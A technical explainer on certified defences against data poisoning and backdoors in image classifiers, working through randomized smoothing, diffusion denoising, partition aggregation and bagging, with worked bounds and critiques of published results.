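Suppose 900 of 1,000 models label the test image a 1. The true probability pA might be 0.9, or it might be 0.88 with a lucky draw of noise. The usual remedy is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the value of pA at which 900 or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. For α = 0.001 this is about 0.867. With σ = 0.5 and 1 − pA as the bound for pB, the radius is 0.56, compared with 0.64 if pA were known to be 0.9. By the same calculation, A needs about 550 of the 1,000 votes to get any certificate.

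In step 2, the defender uses the same votes to choose label A and to bound its probability, which favours labels that got extra votes by chance. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by guessing A from 100 votes and bounding pA with 100,000 fresh ones. This is practical when a vote takes one pass of an image through a network, but few people will want to train 100 models just to pick a label. Jia and colleagues use all the votes for both purposes and divide α by the number of labels, so that the bounds for all labels hold simultaneously. RAB's second algorithm also reuses its votes, so strictly it should make this correction too. The correction has little effect. With ten labels and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, it lowers the bound for pA from 0.9931 to 0.9908.

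### A unanimous vote, worked to the end

Take the most favourable case, in which all 1,000 models label the image a 1. If pA were p, this would happen with probability p to the power 1,000. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives

pA ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931.

The label 7 has no votes, and the upper bound for its probability is 1 − 0.9931, or 0.0069. Φ⁻¹ of these two numbers is 2.463 and −2.463, so with σ = 0.5 the total radius is

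(0.5/2) × (2.463 + 2.463) = 1.23.

If six training images carry the trigger, dividing by √6 gives a radius of 0.50 per image, enough to cover changing one pixel by half the range from black to white. If 2,500 images carry it, dividing by 50 gives 0.025, or a change of about six grey levels in one pixel. In RAB's MNIST experiment, a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against a trigger of norm 0.1 even if the attacker puts it on all 60 fine-tuning images.

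For ImageNette, with 200 models and σ = 0.2, unanimity proves only that pA is at least 0.966, and the total radius is 0.37.

These values are the largest radii that each number of models can certify, however robust the classifier is. Poisoning could not affect a procedure that ignored its training set and always answered "1", so its true radius would be infinite, but 1,000 votes would still certify a radius of only 1.23.

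| Number of models, all voting for A | Lower bound for pA (α = 0.001) | Largest radius as a multiple of σ | Largest radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

Training ten times as many models as RAB did would raise the cap on the certified radius by 30%, and doubling the cap would take more than 16 million models. Cohen and colleagues pointed out this slow growth in 2019 for test-time smoothing, where 100,000 votes on a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. It is a much bigger problem here because each vote requires training a model.

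The cap also explains why certified accuracy in the published graphs drops straight to zero after falling gently as the radius grows. The drop comes at the radius certified by a unanimous vote, which depends on N, α and σ, so it doesn't mark the point where the defence breaks down.

Voráček (2024) shows in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* how to raise the cap slightly without training more models. The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because, when pA is very high, its real error rate is zero rather than α, so part of the permitted error goes unused. Voráček's method uses this leftover error by having the defender draw a random number w between 0 and 1, which must be done only once. For a unanimous vote, this amounts to replacing α with α/w. In the MNIST example, w = 0.5 raises the radius from 1.23 to 1.25, and w = 0.1 raises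 it to 1.30. If w is below 0.001, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, but this happens only once in a thousand draws, exactly as often as the error rate permits. Voráček proves that every other confidence interval for this problem is more conservative.

### Choosing σ

More noise raises the cap but makes the models less accurate. In an appendix, Weber and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs, a tenth of which carried a one-pixel trigger of norm 1. At radius 0.05, certified accuracy was 52.5% with σ = 0.5 and 37.3% with σ = 1. At radius 0.5 it was 19.7% and 21.0%, so the noisier ensemble had only just overtaken the other. (These networks also had differentially private training, which adds noise to the training steps themselves. Weber and colleagues had hoped that this extra smoothness would help, but saw no significant gain in certified accuracy.)

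A sensible way to choose σ is to start from the attack. To cover the trigger on the six 1s (total norm 0.24) with σ = 0.1, all 1,000 models would have to agree. With σ = 0.25 the bound for pA has to reach 0.84, and with σ = 0.5 it has to reach 0.69. The defender can train a few models at each noise level and see which level has the most predictions that meet the bound required at that level.

The defender should choose σ using data other than the training set that the certificates will cover. The theorem compares two training sets at the same σ. If σ depends on the training set, poisoning might change it, and the proof does not cover that case. σ also has to be the same in both algorithms. On the code page for RAB, *Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, the user enters σ separately for training and evaluation, and the examples use the same value for both. A larger value at evaluation would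 make every radius too large, because the radius would be multiplied by a higher noise level than the one used in training.

### One ensemble, many test inputs

If one training run takes an hour, 1,000 of them take six weeks on a single machine. The runs are independent, so a defender with enough machines can do them all at once, but the total computation stays the same. Weber and colleagues list this computation first among RAB's limitations. Jia and colleagues wrote that methods that train N classifiers on the whole training set do not scale, so they compared such methods with their own only on the 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Fine-tuning on 60 images avoids the problem, but the certificate then doesn't cover the rest of the data.

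The first algorithm doesn't use the test image, so one ensemble works for any number of inputs. Once the ensemble is trained, computing a certificate for an input takes one pass through each of the N models.

With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over the 10,000 MNIST test images, that allows an average of ten wrong certificates, which hardly affects certified accuracy. But all 10,000 certificates depend on the same 1,000 draws of noise, so their errors may be correlated. An unlucky ensemble might produce hundreds of wrong certificates, even if most ensembles produce none.

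Anyone who needs all the certificates to hold at once can use the Bonferroni correction, as Jia and colleagues do, and divide α by the number of test inputs. The chance that even one certificate is wrong is then at most α. For 10,000 inputs, the error rate per input becomes one in ten million, but this only lowers the cap in the MNIST example from 1.23 to 1.07. With 200 models and σ = 0.2, the loss is proportionally larger, from 0.37 to 0.28.

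Both versions assume that the choice of test inputs didn't depend on the ensemble. An attacker who has a copy of the 1,000 models can search for an image on which they happen to agree much more than a fresh set of models would, which makes the confidence bound for that image invalid. An attacker who fixes the trigger before training can't do this, but the possibility of such a search is still a reason to keep the models private.

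Voráček explains that it is invalid to train 200 models and then train more only if some inputs fail to get a certificate, even though this would save money. The first attempt already uses the full allowed failure probability α, which leaves none for a second. A valid alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with probability 1 − α, so the defender may check any of them and stop. In one version, the defender updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and gives the k-th update an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the rates add up to α.

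Not fixing the number of models in advance reduces the certified radius moderately. After 1,024 unanimous votes with σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.14, compared with 1.24 if the defender had committed to 1,024 models beforehand. Stopping early can save a lot of computation in test-time smoothing, because many inputs need few votes. A RAB ensemble gains less, because every model votes on all inputs and training has to continue until the hardest input that matters has enough votes.

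### An exact method for nearest neighbours

The defender can skip the sampling if the model is a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set, finds the K training examples most similar to the test input, and returns their most common label. This classifier needs no training run, and Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the exact vote probabilities under Gaussian noise.

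The squared distance between the test input and a noisy training example follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution that depends only on the noise level, the number of pixels and the distance before noise is added. Weber and colleagues sort distances into L bands, so each training example has a known probability of landing in each band. The noise is independent across examples, so the bands they land in are also independent.

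With K = 3, the classifier returns "1" if, for example, the three nearest neighbours are two 1s and a 7. To find the probability of this, the algorithm computes, for every training example and every band, the probability that the example lies in that band and is the third nearest. If the example is a 7, exactly two 1s and no other 7s must be closer. The algorithm computes the probability for each label separately, adding one training example at a time and updating the probability that zero, one or two of them are closer, and then multiplies the results. Summing over all examples, bands and combinations that produce a "1" gives the exact probability of that label.

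For n training examples and C labels, the running time grows at most in proportion to

K^(2+C) × n² × L × C.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the training set, and a faster version for K = 1 is linear. The exponent includes the number of labels, so the time bound is low enough to be useful for spam detection but too high for classifying photographs into a thousand classes.

Since pA and pB are exact, the certificate has no error rate and no cap from sampling. Weber and colleagues used K = 3 and 200 bands, and certified one input in 2.5 seconds. They report that this is two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST, and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. The networks would then take between 5 and 18 seconds per input. That is far too little time to train 1,000 of them, so the comparison presumably leaves out training time, which would increase the exact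 method's advantage.

The exact method's weakness is its classifier. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise photographs, and the method classified only 22% of CIFAR-10 images correctly even without any defence. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, it classified 98% correctly. The exact method is clearly the better choice for small tables of this kind.

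### Mistakes that void a certificate

Several of the mistakes below produce radii that are too large. With the standard bound, no radius can exceed the one for a unanimous vote of N models, so a reported radius above that limit means there is an error.

- The defender uses the raw vote share as pA. A unanimous vote then gives pA = 1 and an infinite radius.
- The defender uses a lower confidence bound for pB, where the theorem needs an upper one. Weber and colleagues actually describe their procedure this way. With no votes for B, the lower bound is 0 and the radius is again infinite. Their accuracy curves do drop to zero at a finite radius, so this is probably only a slip in the wording.
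- The defender runs each model on 100 noisy copies of the test image and counts 100,000 votes from 1,000 models. Votes from the same model aren't independent, so the bound for pA is too high. The number of votes in the calculation exceeds the number of models.
- The defender chooses σ for each input after seeing the votes. Suppose there are ensembles at three noise levels, and each image gets the largest of its three radii. The confidence bound now has three chances to fail. Worse, the prediction comes from a rule that picks among three smoothed classifiers, and poisoning might make the rule pick a different one, with a different label. Exact probabilities would not solve this. It shows when σ varies from input to input under the standard formula. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSBD*, do fit the noise to each sample, and they had to devise another certification method because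 the existing ones no longer applied.
- The defender throws out models that trained badly and draws new noise to replace them. The remaining votes are no longer a fair sample. The log shows more noise draws than models. (Restarting a failed run on the same noisy images is fine if the rule for doing so is part of the training procedure.)
- The training code draws fresh noise every time it passes over the data. This is normal practice when the noise is only there to make a network tolerate noisy inputs, and it is an easy mistake to make here. A model that sees 100 noisy copies of an image can average them, which cuts the noise to a tenth, and the true certified radius is a tenth of the reported one. In the code, the noise is inside the training loop and not before it. The models may also look surprisingly accurate for their σ.
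- Some of the original training data reaches the model without noise, for example because the defender used it to decide when to stop training or to produce the "pretrained" weights. The proof covers only what passes through the noise. It shows when any step of the training code still reads the original images after the noisy copy exists, or when the pretraining data and the certified data overlap.
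- The defender rescales the images before adding the noise and forgets to convert the radius back. If the code divides pixel values by 0.3, every alteration becomes more than three times as long, and a radius of 1.23 on the new scale is only 0.37 on the old one. The pixel values no longer run from 0 to 1 at the point where the noise comes in.

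## Denoising the training images first

A large certified radius requires a lot of noise, but models learn badly from noisy images. Hong and colleagues ease this conflict by adding Gaussian noise to every training image, removing most of it with a diffusion model, and training on the result. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to predict what a noisy image looked like before the noise was added, and the defender can download a pretrained one.

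The method is meant for clean-label poisoning, the attack for which an l2 certificate gives its full guarantee. The paper first appeared in March 2024, and a revision followed in June 2025 under the title *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. The first version claimed a guarantee for perturbations bounded in any p-norm, a family of length measures that includes l2. The revised abstract claims it only for l2, the norm Gaussian noise supports. It mentions l∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, only as a second way of limiting the attacks in the tests. The main attack results did not change.

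### From the noise level to a timestep

For each model in the ensemble, the defender takes four steps:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Find the timestep at which the diffusion model expects that amount of noise.
3. Let the diffusion model restore each image in a single pass.
4. Train a model on the restored images and record its label for the test image.

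One batch of models then votes to pick the label A, and the votes of a fresh batch give the usual confidence bound on its probability pA. RAB adds noise to the test image because its models were trained only on noisy images. Here the models are trained on denoised images that look fairly natural, so the test image stays unchanged.

Step 2 is needed because diffusion models use a slightly different recipe for noise. In training, they see images of the form

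xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where the timestep t sets αₜ, which falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. The image x shrinks as well, which doesn't happen in randomized smoothing. Dividing by √αₜ restores x to full size and leaves noise with a variance of (1 − αₜ)/αₜ. The defender therefore looks for the t at which

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, or αₜ = 1/(1 + σ²).

For σ = 0.5 this gives αₜ = 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.89, and passes it to the diffusion model with the matching t. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) worked out this match between σ and t for noise on test images in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also describes it.

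These diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the range of 0 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve every radius before they report it. Hong and colleagues also describe their images on the wider scale, but their algorithm returns the radius without halving it, and they measure attacks on the scale from 0 to 1. If their σ is on the wider scale, their radii are half as large on the scale used for the attacks.

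A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on images restored in one pass. Those images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the long process produces sharp details that may belong to a different object. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising one network's accuracy on restored CIFAR-10 images from 64% to 73% at σ = 0.5. But it called the diffusion model 35 times per image, which is a lot of computation when the defender has to restore the whole training set for every vote.

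### Why the proof still holds

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any deterministic or random function of the noisy data. RAB's function was "train, then classify x", and here it is "denoise, train, then classify x", so the theorem still applies. The guessing game from the derivation also shows this, because someone trying to tell whether a noisy training set came from D or D + Δ can run a denoiser on it first, and the lowest possible miss rate already allows for that. Processing after the noise therefore can't make the two cases easier to tell apart, provided it doesn't use the original images again.

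For someone who knows only the vote shares, the formula is exactly as tight with denoising as without it, although Hong and colleagues remark that denoising may make the guarantee a bit loose. Denoising raises pA, because models trained on better images agree more often. For noise on test images, denoising improved certified accuracy considerably. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 43% without denoising. Carlini and colleagues reached 56% with a diffusion model and a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, and 64% after tuning the classifier on denoised images.

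Hong and colleagues use 1 − pA as the bound for the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). The method therefore abstains unless A has more than half the votes.

### The certification run

For the certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each on an A100 graphics processor, which adds up to 1.7 days of computing. This improves on RAB, which fine-tuned on 0.1% of the data, because the certificate now covers the full training set of 50,000 images. The 15 seconds probably don't include denoising, though. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on the same kind of processor. At that speed, denoising 50,000 images would take about a minute, and doing so 10,000 times would take about a week.

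The models' accuracy on clean test images fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. Hong and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the radius for several values of σ, and describe the result as the first non-trivial certified robustness to clean-label poisoning. The number of models limits the radius these curves can reach. Even if all 10,000 had used the same σ and agreed on an image, the radius would be at most 3.2σ (with an error rate of 0.001), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 3.2 for σ = 1.

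### Attacks on fine-tuned models

In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues ran seven published attacks on CIFAR-10, each 100 times with different target images, and let the attacker alter 500 of the 50,000 training images. The attacker could change each of these images by up to 16 grey levels per colour value in the l∞ attacks, or by an l2 norm of up to roughly 3.5 to 6.5 in the l2 attacks.

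Five of the attacks aim at transfer learning, where the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope move the poisoned images close to the target in the network's internal representation. The other two are backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled images. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew the network and its weights, with the l2 version first and the l∞ version second.

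| Attack (l2 / l∞) | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 99 / 69 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Convex Polytope | 16 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 / 100 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | – / 1 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 1 | – / 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | – / 7 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
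| *Accuracy of the model* | 94 / 93–94 | 93 / 93 | 92–93 / 93 | 85–88 / 91 | 77–80 / 87–88 |

These are very good results. At σ = 0.1, the defence all but eliminates attacks that otherwise nearly always work, and it costs less than one point of accuracy. (The two backdoors hardly worked to begin with, so they are a weak test.)

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the defence needed more noise. With σ = 0.1, the success rate of Poison Frogs fell from 79% to 3% and that of Convex Polytope from 95% to 15%, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to between 10% and 15%.

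### Attacks on models trained from scratch

The other two attacks work on networks that start from random weights. Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction that would teach the wrong label for the target. Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor. The success rates below, in percent, are again for an attacker who knows the network.

| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
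|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, l2 | 71 | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Witches' Brew, l∞ | 65 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Sleeper Agent, l2 | 40.5 | 66.5 | 19.5 | 13 |
| Sleeper Agent, l∞ | 35 | 17 | 8 | 9.5 |
| *Accuracy of the model* | 92 | 84–87 | 72–73 | 46–47 |

Weak denoising made the l2 version of Sleeper Agent more successful. Its success rate also rose when the attacker didn't know the network, but by less, from 39.5% to 44.5%. The reason isn't clear, but a defender can't assume that a little denoising is always better than none.

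Both versions of the abstract report that the defence cuts attack success to 0–16% "with only a negligible drop" in accuracy. When the model is trained from scratch, no single noise level achieves both. At σ = 0.1 the accuracy is tolerable, but three of the four attacks in the table succeed more than 16% of the time. At σ = 0.25 accuracy is down about 20 points. With still more noise, the success rate is not very informative, because a ten-class model with 41% accuracy will give a target the attacker's label about 7% of the time by chance. At σ = 1 the two l∞ attacks succeeded 7% and 10% of the time.

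Part of the accuracy loss may come from training on blurry images and testing on sharp ones. The proof would still hold if the defender also added noise to the test image and then denoised it, which might help.

Hong and colleagues also compared their denoising defence at σ = 0.1 with several others, using l∞ attacks. Denoising was the best defence against Bullseye Polytope. Against Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, which target training from scratch, it did slightly worse than FrieNDs, an uncertified defence that trains with noise chosen to do little harm to accuracy. FrieNDs held Witches' Brew to 8% success and Sleeper Agent to 14%, with an accuracy of about 87.5%. Denoising held them to 9% and 17%, with an accuracy of about 86%.

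### A single model has no certificate

In practice, a defender can denoise the training set once and train one model, which Hong and colleagues found was enough to stop most attacks. This takes little more computation than ordinary training. But one vote is almost no evidence about pA. With an error rate of 0.001, ten models must all agree to show that pA is above one half, and the radius is then still close to zero. The certificate applies to the ensemble's vote, and any single model may be in the minority whose predictions the poison would change.

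Some ways of making the single model more accurate would also void the certificate for an ensemble. One is to train for five to ten passes over the tampered images before switching to the denoised ones, which raised accuracy by at most about two points. This voids the certificate because the poisoned images reach the model without any noise. Hong and colleagues write early in the paper that the guarantee still holds because the training process is unaltered. In their discussion they are more careful, and write that they can repair the accuracy "as long as we do not need certified robustness".

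The proof still holds if training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large separate collection of photographs, provided the attacker can't alter that collection. Pretraining also helped much more. Against Witches' Brew at σ = 0.25, accuracy rose from 72% to 79% and the attack never succeeded.

### A typical attack next to the certified radii

An attack that changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 16 grey levels has a norm of

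√(3 × 32 × 32) × 16/255 = 3.48.

With an l2 norm of 3.48 per image, the total norm over 500 images, or 1% of the training set, is 3.48 × √500, about 78. Some of the l2 attacks allowed up to 6.43 per image, for a total of up to about 144.

The largest radius that 10,000 unanimous models can certify at σ = 1 is 3.2, about 1/24 the size of the typical attack and too small to cover even one image poisoned at full strength. At σ = 0.25, the attack is almost 100 times the largest possible radius. A certificate with that radius covers 500 poisoned images only if each changes by less than 0.036, which is equivalent to changing one colour value in each image by nine grey levels.

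Hong and colleagues describe their provable guarantee as an l∞ norm of 2, which means two grey levels per colour value. A change of that size has an l2 norm of 0.43 on one image and 9.7 on 500, so at σ = 0.25 no certificate could cover it on more than three images. They seem to have treated a radius for the whole training set as if it applied to each image separately. Their remark that σ = 0.25 is the theoretical requirement against these attacks has the same problem, because certifying a total l2 norm of 78 would require a σ of at least 24.

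The method came closer to certifying against the attack in a smaller test, which used the benchmark's original setup. There the attacker alters 25 of 2,500 images by eight grey levels, for a total norm of 8.7. Even at a noise level of σ = 2, the method could certify a norm of at most 6.4, and the model's accuracy was 27%.

The proof therefore doesn't explain why the attacks failed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the certified worst case and what the attacks achieved is extremely large. They note that with noise on test images, a practical attacker gets within a few points of the certified worst case. For poisoning, they suggest that either current attacks are weak or the certificate is loose. Both are probably true. The formula can't be tightened without information beyond the votes, and most of the attacks tested followed published recipes that don't account for a denoiser.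 An attack optimised against the diffusion model would presumably do better, though it's hard to guess by how much.

### Does the diffusion model need clean data?

The proof compares training on the poisoned set with training on the clean set, using the same fixed diffusion model to denoise both, so the diffusion model must not depend on the training set under attack. Its own training data needn't be clean. If the defender trained it on the poisoned images, clean images would have produced a different diffusion model, and the certificate doesn't cover that change. If an attacker has poisoned the diffusion model separately, the certificate still holds but offers little protection, because the diffusion model does the same damage whether or not the training set is poisoned.

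The experiments may rest on a stronger assumption, that the defender has a denoiser trained on clean copies of the images the attacker alters. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used was trained only on CIFAR-10, and Hong and colleagues cite the same work for their off-the-shelf denoisers. A defender who had those clean copies could train on them directly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, object to earlier diffusion defences because one needed the entire clean training set and another needed 20% of it. ECLIPSE trains its diffusion model from scratch on clean images that amount to less than 5% of the training set, copied many times over. In its tests, it took less Gaussian noise to hide fine-grained patterns than broad, smooth ones, so one noise level doesn't suit every poison. ECLIPSE is an uncertified defence against a different attack, which alters all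 the training images to ruin the model's general accuracy. But a small protected set of clean images would also be enough to make the l2 certificate valid, although the denoising would be somewhat worse.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a faster network that compresses each training image into a limited set of codes and then rebuilds it. This compression is intended to remove the subtle changes made by the poison, but it adds no Gaussian noise, so the argument for an l2 certificate no longer applies.

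## Bagging and partitioning: certifying a number of altered examples

With Gaussian noise, an l2 certificate covers fewer images the further each one moves, because the noise has to mask every change the attacker makes. Voting over subsets avoids this problem. Each base model trains on a small part of the training set, so an altered image can change only the votes of the models that trained on it, however large the alteration. The defender therefore only has to count altered images, and a certificate for ten images covers l2 changes of any size to them.

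### One image, one vote

The simplest version is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020. It assigns each training example to one of m parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by m. One model trains on each part, and the m models vote on the test image. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

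The hash may depend only on the example itself. If the first thousand images went in one part and the next thousand in another, inserting a single image could shift others across every boundary and change all the parts. Training also has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed. Finally, each model may use only the data in its own part. Levine and Feizi corrected the code they started from because it rescaled each part using statistics of the whole training set, which would have let one poisoned image affect every model.

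Suppose ten models vote on an image of a 1, with seven votes for "1" and three for "7". An image that the attacker inserts into the training set lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote switches from "1" to "7", which cuts the lead from four votes to two. A second inserted image can make it 5–5, and "1" still wins because ties go to the lower label. A third can overturn the result, so the certificate covers two insertions or deletions. If the image were a 7, with seven votes for "7" and three for "1", the tie would go to "1" and the certificate would cover only one insertion or deletion.

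In general, let A be the winner with n_A votes and B a rival with n_B. The prediction stays the same for up to

⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 if not, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The defender takes the smallest value over all rivals. A rewritten image counts as two changes, because its new pixel sum may move it to a different part and so affect two votes.

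This bound involves no sampling, so it has no error rate. It holds for any number of test inputs, even ones that an attacker picked after studying the models. Training also takes little compute, because each example goes into only one model. Levine and Feizi's 1,200 MNIST models took about 20 seconds each, or under seven hours in total on one graphics processor.

However, m models cannot certify more than m/2 changes, and splitting the training data into more parts leaves fewer images for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, including some for GTSRB, a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

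| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

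The method works very well on digits. A model trained on about two examples of each digit classifies half the test images correctly, and 3,000 such models together classify 93% correctly. Models for photographs need far more training data, so the defender can split the training set into only a few parts, and the certificates cover very few altered examples.

### Random subsamples

Bagging trains each base model on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n examples in the training set. Statisticians had long used it to make predictions more accurate, and Jia and colleagues proved in 2020 that it also certifies them against poisoning.

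If the attacker rewrites r examples, a single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n. A whole subsample avoids them with probability

V = (1 − r/n)^k.

When 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are altered and each subsample has 100 images, V is 0.846. About 15% of the models are trained on at least one altered image.

The Neyman-Pearson argument now applies to subsamples instead of noisy training sets. A subsample that avoids the r examples is equally likely to have come from the original training set or the altered one. Any other subsample contains an original or altered version of one of those examples, which reveals its source. Uniform noise led to the same situation, and V takes the place of the overlap between the two boxes, so A again stays ahead if

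V > 1 − (pA − pB)/2.

Substituting for V and solving for r gives the certified number of rewritten examples:

r < n · (1 − (1 − (pA − pB)/2)^(1/k)).

Jia and colleagues prove that this bound is black-box tight. If the attacker can only delete examples, the certified number is at least twice as large, because a deletion removes subsamples that voted for A without creating poisoned ones that vote for B. Mixing rewriting, deleting and inserting is no worse than rewriting alone.

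In the earlier MNIST example, with 900 votes out of 1,000, pA is at least 0.867 and pB at most 0.133. For k = 100, the certificate covers about 270 rewritten images, or about 790 deleted ones if the attacker can only delete. If the vote is unanimous, it covers 406 rewritten images, and with infinitely many models it would cover 414. Training more models therefore gains almost nothing here, whereas the Gaussian radius keeps growing slowly as the defender adds votes. A smaller k raises the limit. Subsamples of 30 images allow a certificate of up to 1,343 rewritten images, if the models can still learn to read digits from 30 examples.

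Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 convolutional networks for each dataset. Their standard subsample size k was 30 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, and they corrected the error rate so that all 10,000 certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. On MNIST with k = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% against any change to 100 images. On the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, with k = 50, it was 96.95% against 50 altered images. Two older methods, one based on differential privacy and the other on random flips of pixels and labels, certified no predictions against 50 altered images. Certified accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, but it rose significantly when the base models used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

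In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report better results for partition aggregation than for random methods on CIFAR-10. Partition aggregation certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned examples and about 34% against twenty, while the random methods stayed below 40% and 25%. The comparison is fair for inserted images but less clear for rewritten ones, because ten rewritten images count as twenty changes under partition aggregation, so its 34% must be compared with bagging's "below 40%". Wang, Levine and Feizi also object that a random method's errors accumulate in an online service that answers an unlimited number of queries. The defender would have to train a new ensemble from time to time, which partition aggregation does not require.

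### Getting more from the same votes

Partition aggregation assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for A into a vote for B. Some examples can't do this, because the model they would affect already votes for B. With one model per part, that fact doesn't improve the certificate, because the attacker can choose parts whose models vote for A.

Finite aggregation, proposed by Wang, Levine and Feizi, makes such aiming less effective. It splits the training set into m × d small parts instead of m, and gives each part to d different models. With m × d models in all, each still trains on 1/m of the data and each example still reaches 1/m of the models. But each example now affects a fixed group of d models, which rarely all vote for A. Suppose d = 4, and two models in a group vote for A, one for B and one for some other label. If poison turns all four to B, A's lead over B shrinks by two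 for each A vote, by one for the other label, and not at all for the existing B vote. The total is five, whereas the older bound would assume eight. To certify r changes, the defender adds up the damage from the r most damaging groups and checks that A would still lead.

With m = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain was 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on GTSRB. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

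A majority vote uses only each model's top label. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the scores that each neural network gives the other labels. The first round finds the two labels with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose ten models cast five votes for "1", three for "7" and two for "4". The label "1" leads by two votes, but if both models that chose "4" score "1" above "7", its lead grows to four in the second round.

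The run-off also gives the attacker new options. The attacker might eliminate "1" in the first round, or promote "4" to the run-off if "1" would lose to "4" more easily than to "7". The certificate has to cover whichever of these attacks needs the fewest altered examples. Even so, the run-off improved on finite aggregation by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. In some cases, a run-off among the models of plain partition aggregation did better than finite aggregation that used 32 times as much training.

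*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) may explain why these gains are modest. It proposes that if a learner needs at least s clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than some constant multiple of n/s poisoned examples. Partition aggregation with parts of about s examples already reaches that order of magnitude. If the conjecture is right, better voting can improve only the constant, and large gains have to come from models that learn from fewer examples. The results with pretrained features are consistent with this.

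### When the attacker changes only labels

A certificate for any change to r examples also covers r changed labels, but a defender who can trust the images can do much better. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each training label at random with probability q, in the way that RAB adds noise to pixels. To measure how well this hides an attack, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. Each label that the attacker flips adds the same amount to it, so for two classes the prediction is safe from r flips if

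r · (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ · ln(4p(1 − p)),

where p is the winner's share of the votes.

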